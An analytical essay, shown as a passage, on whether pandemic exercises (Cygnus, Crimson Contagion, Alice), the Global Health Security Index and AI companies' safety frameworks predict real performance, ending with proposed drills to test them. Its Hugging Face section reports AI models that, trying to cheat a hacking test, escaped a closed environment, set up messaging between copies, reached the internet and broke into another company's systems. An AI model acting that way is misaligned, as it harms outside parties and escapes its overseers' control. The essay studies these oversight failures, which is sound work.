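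The record would have to include models that fell just short. If a company judged a dozen models to be slightly below a threshold and none slightly above, an auditor should suspect that it was adjusting its tests or its reading of them. Changes of wording could reveal a similar pattern. Suppose that eight revisions each altered the outcome for an existing model. If the company's commercial interests had no influence, and each change was equally likely to help or hinder a release, the chance that all eight would help is:

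0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004

Real revisions come in groups and often have good technical reasons, so this would be a cause for investigation rather than proof.

The most informative case would be one in which executives wanted to release a model but held it back because it had crossed a threshold, with no recent accident to give them another reason for caution. Astra can't be that case, because the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks before.

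## Whether scenarios and scores prepare anyone for the event that comes

Covid-19 is the best available test of emergency exercises and readiness scores. Britain and the United States both did badly, although both had rehearsed an influenza pandemic within the previous four years. They had also taken the top two places in a new international ranking of preparedness in October 2019.

### Exercise Cygnus

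From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal of an influenza pandemic close to the government's worst case. According to the organisers' account, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), players from 13 government departments, the health services, eight local emergency planning groups and six prisons stayed at their usual desks as far as possible. They phoned and emailed one another and prepared for four simulated meetings of the COBR crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of the response. Up to half the population would be affected, between 200,000 and 400,000 people could die, and the vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

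The organisers thought the chain of command was sound, but concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. They drew 22 lessons. Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and some organisations named in the 2011 national strategy no longer existed. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local staff doubted that social care could support them. Participants also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment without evidence of how the public would react.

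Officials did act on some of this. They drafted an emergency bill, which ministers could quickly adapt for Covid-19, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). A progress table published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) shows that they also reviewed dormant research contracts, including one for rapid telephone surveys about official messages during a pandemic.

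Much of the remaining work stalled. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett. Officials had moved to planning for a no-deal departure from the European Union. Hallett doesn't accept that shift as the whole explanation, because the board was already going to miss its 2018 deadline.

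The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) states that officials had "taken forward" actions on all 22 recommendations. An internal table from June 2020 listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete. Both can be true, because an action can be taken forward without being finished. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

### Crimson Contagion

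The American exercise took place months before the real pandemic. From 13 to 16 August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed the response to an outbreak in which tourists carried a new influenza virus out of China. The players received a forecast of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States. They came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many other organisations.

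HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists weaknesses that COVID-19 made familiar a few months later. HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay them. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and other countries would be trying to buy the same goods. In the exercise, states did not know which federal office to ask for help, and they closed schools at different times.

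HHS completed its report in January 2020. According to *Biodefense* (2021), a Government Accountability Office study, HHS officials said they had been too busy with Covid-19 to address the findings. FEMA had also run out of time. In March the government adapted its 2018 pandemic plan, adding arrangements for either HHS or FEMA to lead.

Five months was too short to build mask factories, but lack of time is a weaker excuse for the other problems. GAO examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks between 2009 and 2019 and found 155 weaknesses that involved more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordinating the response or sharing information, and these problems recurred throughout the decade.

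### The wrong scenario and the ignored lesson

Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The strategy aimed mainly to manage the illness and death from a pandemic, with little thought about stopping one, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. No exercise in any of the four UK nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Mengesha and colleagues add that the influenza plans did not account for how much people without symptoms would spread the virus.

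The late start of both exercises was a problem, as well as the choice of disease. Cygnus began in week seven, and Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first American case, so the players in both faced an outbreak that was already too large to stop. If the organisers had kept influenza but started with the first ten patients, somebody would have had to ask about testing, tracing and borders, and the exercises might have taught them as much as a different virus would have.

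Britain had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, in February 2016, used a scenario in which an outbreak of MERS, a deadly respiratory disease, grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the Korean response and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

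The health department never made anyone responsible for the 12 actions, and officials completed neither the briefing paper nor the work on quarantine. The department also suspended a separate study of quarantine in East Asia to reduce its workload. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn until 2022, through the inquiry, that Alice had taken place.

| What needed doing | Where the lesson came from | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
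|---|---|---|
| Draft emergency legislation | Cygnus | Officials had written a bill |
| Make sure social care could take hospital patients | Cygnus | Unfinished |
| Compare quarantine with self-isolation | Alice | Not done |
| Give HHS the authority and money to lead | Crimson Contagion | Unresolved |
| Build mass testing and contact tracing | No exercise had rehearsed it | Britain had only a small-scale system |

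Only the last row is mainly a failure to imagine the right event. Planners can reduce such failures by varying the disease and the starting date, and by inviting outsiders to ask "what if". Hallett recommends a team of outside experts for this purpose, and a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. But more exercises won't fix the problems in the middle three rows, because officials already knew about them. Whoever was responsible for fixing them needed a deadline, a budget and a minister who would ask about progress.

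More varied scenarios did not solve the problem in the United States. GAO could identify the scenario for 71 federal exercises between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 24 involved a deliberate attack, 22 natural influenza, 13 another natural human disease and 12 a disease of animals or plants. This mix was more balanced than the national planning scenarios, most of which were attacks, but the same coordination faults kept appearing.

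Hallett believes Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on the lessons of its exercises. This can't be tested directly, but South Korea's experience offers some support. After its MERS outbreak, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and in January 2020 it began to find and isolate people with Covid-19 early. However, it had learned from a real outbreak, which gives a government a much stronger reason to spend money than an exercise does.

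### The ranking that put the United States and Britain on top

The Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. It also covered their health systems, their compliance with international norms and wider risks such as political instability. The United States came first and the UK second. Hallett thinks the ranking may have reassured British ministers, but says they should have asked what the country was prepared for. The accurate answer would have been that it was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy.

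Researchers soon compared the scores with Covid-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* covers deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 and reports a correlation of 0.31. On this scale 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation that the scores account for:

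0.31² ≈ 0.10

The scores therefore accounted for about a tenth of the differences between countries, and countries with higher scores tended to fare worse. WHO's readiness assessments, the Joint External Evaluations, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reports a similar reversal among the 38 mostly rich members of the OECD. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, the index failed most published tests.

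The date of the comparison made a large difference. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per head in major EU countries and the UK. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, when countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The sample is small, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust verdicts from the first few months, when the virus had spread widely in some countries and hardly at all in others.

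Death rates are also hard to compare because countries that prepare well tend to record their deaths more completely. Suppose a well-prepared country has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records 95 of them, while a poorly prepared country has 120 and records 60. The official figures would make the second country look much safer, although a larger share of its people died. Age differences skew the comparison in the same direction, since Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people and countries with high scores tend to have older populations.

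In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma et al. (2024) corrected for both problems and for national income. The table shows how these corrections changed the result for deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first reported case.

| Death rate used | Difference associated with a 10 per cent higher score | Range of uncertainty |
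|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% lower | 20% lower to no difference |

At 100 days the fully corrected difference was larger, about 16 per cent, with a range of 5 to 25 per cent. Preparedness may have helped most early on, before other countries had time to catch up.

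This is reasonable evidence that the index measures something useful, but it compares whole countries, which differ in many ways besides preparedness and income, so it can't show that raising a country's score would save lives. Some of the researchers also have ties to the index. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), who tested it against age-adjusted excess deaths in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, include members of the team behind an earlier study by the index's own project, described on the GHS Index website. Goldschmidt's later figures support the same conclusion without that connection.

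Even if the relationship is causal, it says little about any one country. Three 10 per cent steps up the scale would be associated with a death rate of:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

That is 27 per cent fewer deaths, while death rates among rich countries varied several-fold. *Explaining covid-19 performance* attributes poor national results to weak social safety nets, underfunded health care, disregard for scientific evidence and failures of political leadership. A country can have good laboratories and leaders who ignore their findings. The index's developers have said that it cannot predict how many people an outbreak will kill. That is a sensible limit on a tool for finding weaknesses, but few people would have read the ranking with that limit in mind.

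### The Hugging Face incident

AI developers have not faced anything comparable to Covid-19, but OpenAI had an emergency in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials. The models were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system was responsible, but not which model.

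OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company had never planned to release. Copies of the model meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and shared what they learned. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. Some copies refused to take part, and a few objected to particular tactics.

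OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework anticipated part of this. It tracked hacking ability and listed models that act independently for long periods or undermine safeguards as subjects for research, but it set no thresholds for those subjects. Below the Critical level, it concentrated on preventing theft during development and on having safeguards ready before release. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the incident happened, so the framework did not require safeguards against what these models might do during a test.

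The testing method added to the danger because the models ran without many of their usual protections. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The test was also extremely hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. The models kept looking for other ways to succeed instead of giving up.

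The framework is meant to prevent catastrophes, and a defender could fairly say that the harm in this incident came nowhere near one. But a more capable model could follow the same route, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The framework had much the same weakness as Cygnus, because it concentrated on a late stage of the danger. OpenAI's planners looked mainly at release, but the harm occurred before then.

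OpenAI also ignored a warning. In late May, one of its teams noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, other staff dealt with a related breakdown in the company's systems, but their leaders did not understand the significance of the messages, and testing resumed. As with Cygnus, the right step was already written down, since OpenAI's incident response plan, outlined publicly that May, named employees as one source of warnings. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must be told of a problem and who can stop a test, and it paused some training.

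OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during these tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because investigators improved their monitoring methods after learning what had happened. Even so, OpenAI's main failure was not using a tool it already had, and a drill might have exposed this. An organiser could have told an engineer that a model in a closed test had reached the internet, then watched whom the engineer called.

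### Grades for safety frameworks

Several groups publish grades for AI companies' safety work. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index consider the frameworks along with companies' answers to a questionnaire and the results of some outside safety tests, then award letter grades. In July 2025 Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI was near the top in both assessments.

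SaferAI's grades measure documents. They can show that a company has not said how much risk it will accept, or that it has promised to monitor its models but not explained how. These findings are useful because customers and regulators can hold a company to a clear promise more easily than to a vague one. But no one reading OpenAI's framework in the spring of 2026 could have learned from it that the monitoring would be off during one test in July.

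The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring performance, since test results are evidence of how models behave, but it provides little evidence of how a company's staff would behave in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold, so graders usually have to take this, the most important fact, on trust.

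OpenAI's good position before the incident resembles the American and British scores in 2019, but one incident can't show that the grades are useless. OpenAI may run more tests on more powerful models than its competitors do, which would give it more chances for something to go wrong. It also published a detailed account of its mistakes, while a less open company with the same problem might still have a clean record.

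### The people an exercise brings together

Defenders of exercises argue that officials learn whom to call, and that this knowledge is useful even when the scenario is wrong. Participants often agree. One player in Cygnus called it a "useful opportunity to get everyone together to look at plans". Others said that people outside the health service had come to see a pandemic as their problem too. During Crimson Contagion, HHS and FEMA staff worked closely to learn what each agency could do. When Covid-19 arrived, the two agencies placed staff in the same coordination centre, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that this was a sign of improvement.

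This evidence is weak, since it consists mostly of the opinions of people who had spent days on the exercises. Officials in five of six FEMA regions and eight of ten states also told GAO that public health and emergency management staff had coordinated badly at the start of the pandemic. GAO had deliberately included some states that took part in Crimson Contagion and some that did not, and officials in all ten described problems with sharing information. Taking part evidently did not prevent these problems, although many of them came from the federal government and could not have been solved by a state's own training.

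Working relationships also disappear as people change jobs. Suppose 15 per cent of officials leave their posts each year, and two of them meet at an exercise. The chance that both are still in post three years later is:

(0.85³)² ≈ 0.38

More than three years passed between Cygnus and Covid-19. The organisers of Cygnus had warned that local groups depended on fading memories of the 2009 pandemic. Relationships are a reason to hold small exercises often, but a poor reason to hold one large exercise every few years. They also form only among the people who take part. Only 8 of the 42 local planning groups took part in Cygnus, and councils had no part in Alice.

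The argument may be stronger for AI, where organisations have had less practice working together. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July. If AI developers and hosting companies had rehearsed almost any attack together, Hugging Face might have had a list of security staff to call, and each developer might have checked its own tests on the day of the announcement.

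### How to find out whether they work

The studies of the health security index show how a test of AI gradings could go wrong. Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents in a year and notices 9 of them, while another has 20 and notices 4. If researchers counted only reported incidents, the more careful company would appear more than twice as dangerous. Companies also differ in how many models they test and how powerful those models are, just as countries differ in the age and income of their populations.

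There are also few companies to compare. With twelve, a correlation between grades and results would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with 0.14 for 195 countries. Researchers would therefore need many observations from each company.

They could get these by planting harmless incidents. With the agreement of senior executives, outside testers would make it appear at unannounced times that a model had reached the internet, copied a file it should not have or contacted another company. They would record three results:

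- whether anyone noticed;
- how long it took to reach a person with the power to stop the model;
- whether the company warned the outsiders who might be affected.

The testers would know how many incidents they had planted, so a company could not improve its record by failing to notice them. The graders would publish their scores before the drills. If companies with higher grades consistently noticed more incidents and acted faster, the grades would predict at least this part of performance. If not, graders should give less weight to documents and more to the drills. Staff may react differently to a real disaster, but a company that misses most planted incidents is unlikely to do better in a real one.

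Exercises are easier to test, because many hospitals, water companies and local authorities could take part. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would hold no exercise, and the second would rehearse a cyberattack by an escaped AI model. The third would hold the same exercise and then assign each lesson an owner, a budget and a deadline. Six months later, all the groups would face a surprise drill with a different scenario, such as a faulty AI system that had been corrupting patient or customer records for weeks.

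Suppose 40 per cent of the organisations that had not held an exercise reached the right people within an hour, compared with 75 per cent of those that had. A study with about 30 organisations in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large. If organisations did better after holding an exercise, even without acting on its lessons, exercises would be worth holding even when planners choose the wrong scenario. If only those that had also acted on the lessons did better, the benefit would come from acting on them. Repeating the drill two or three years later would show how much of the benefit lasted after people had changed jobs.
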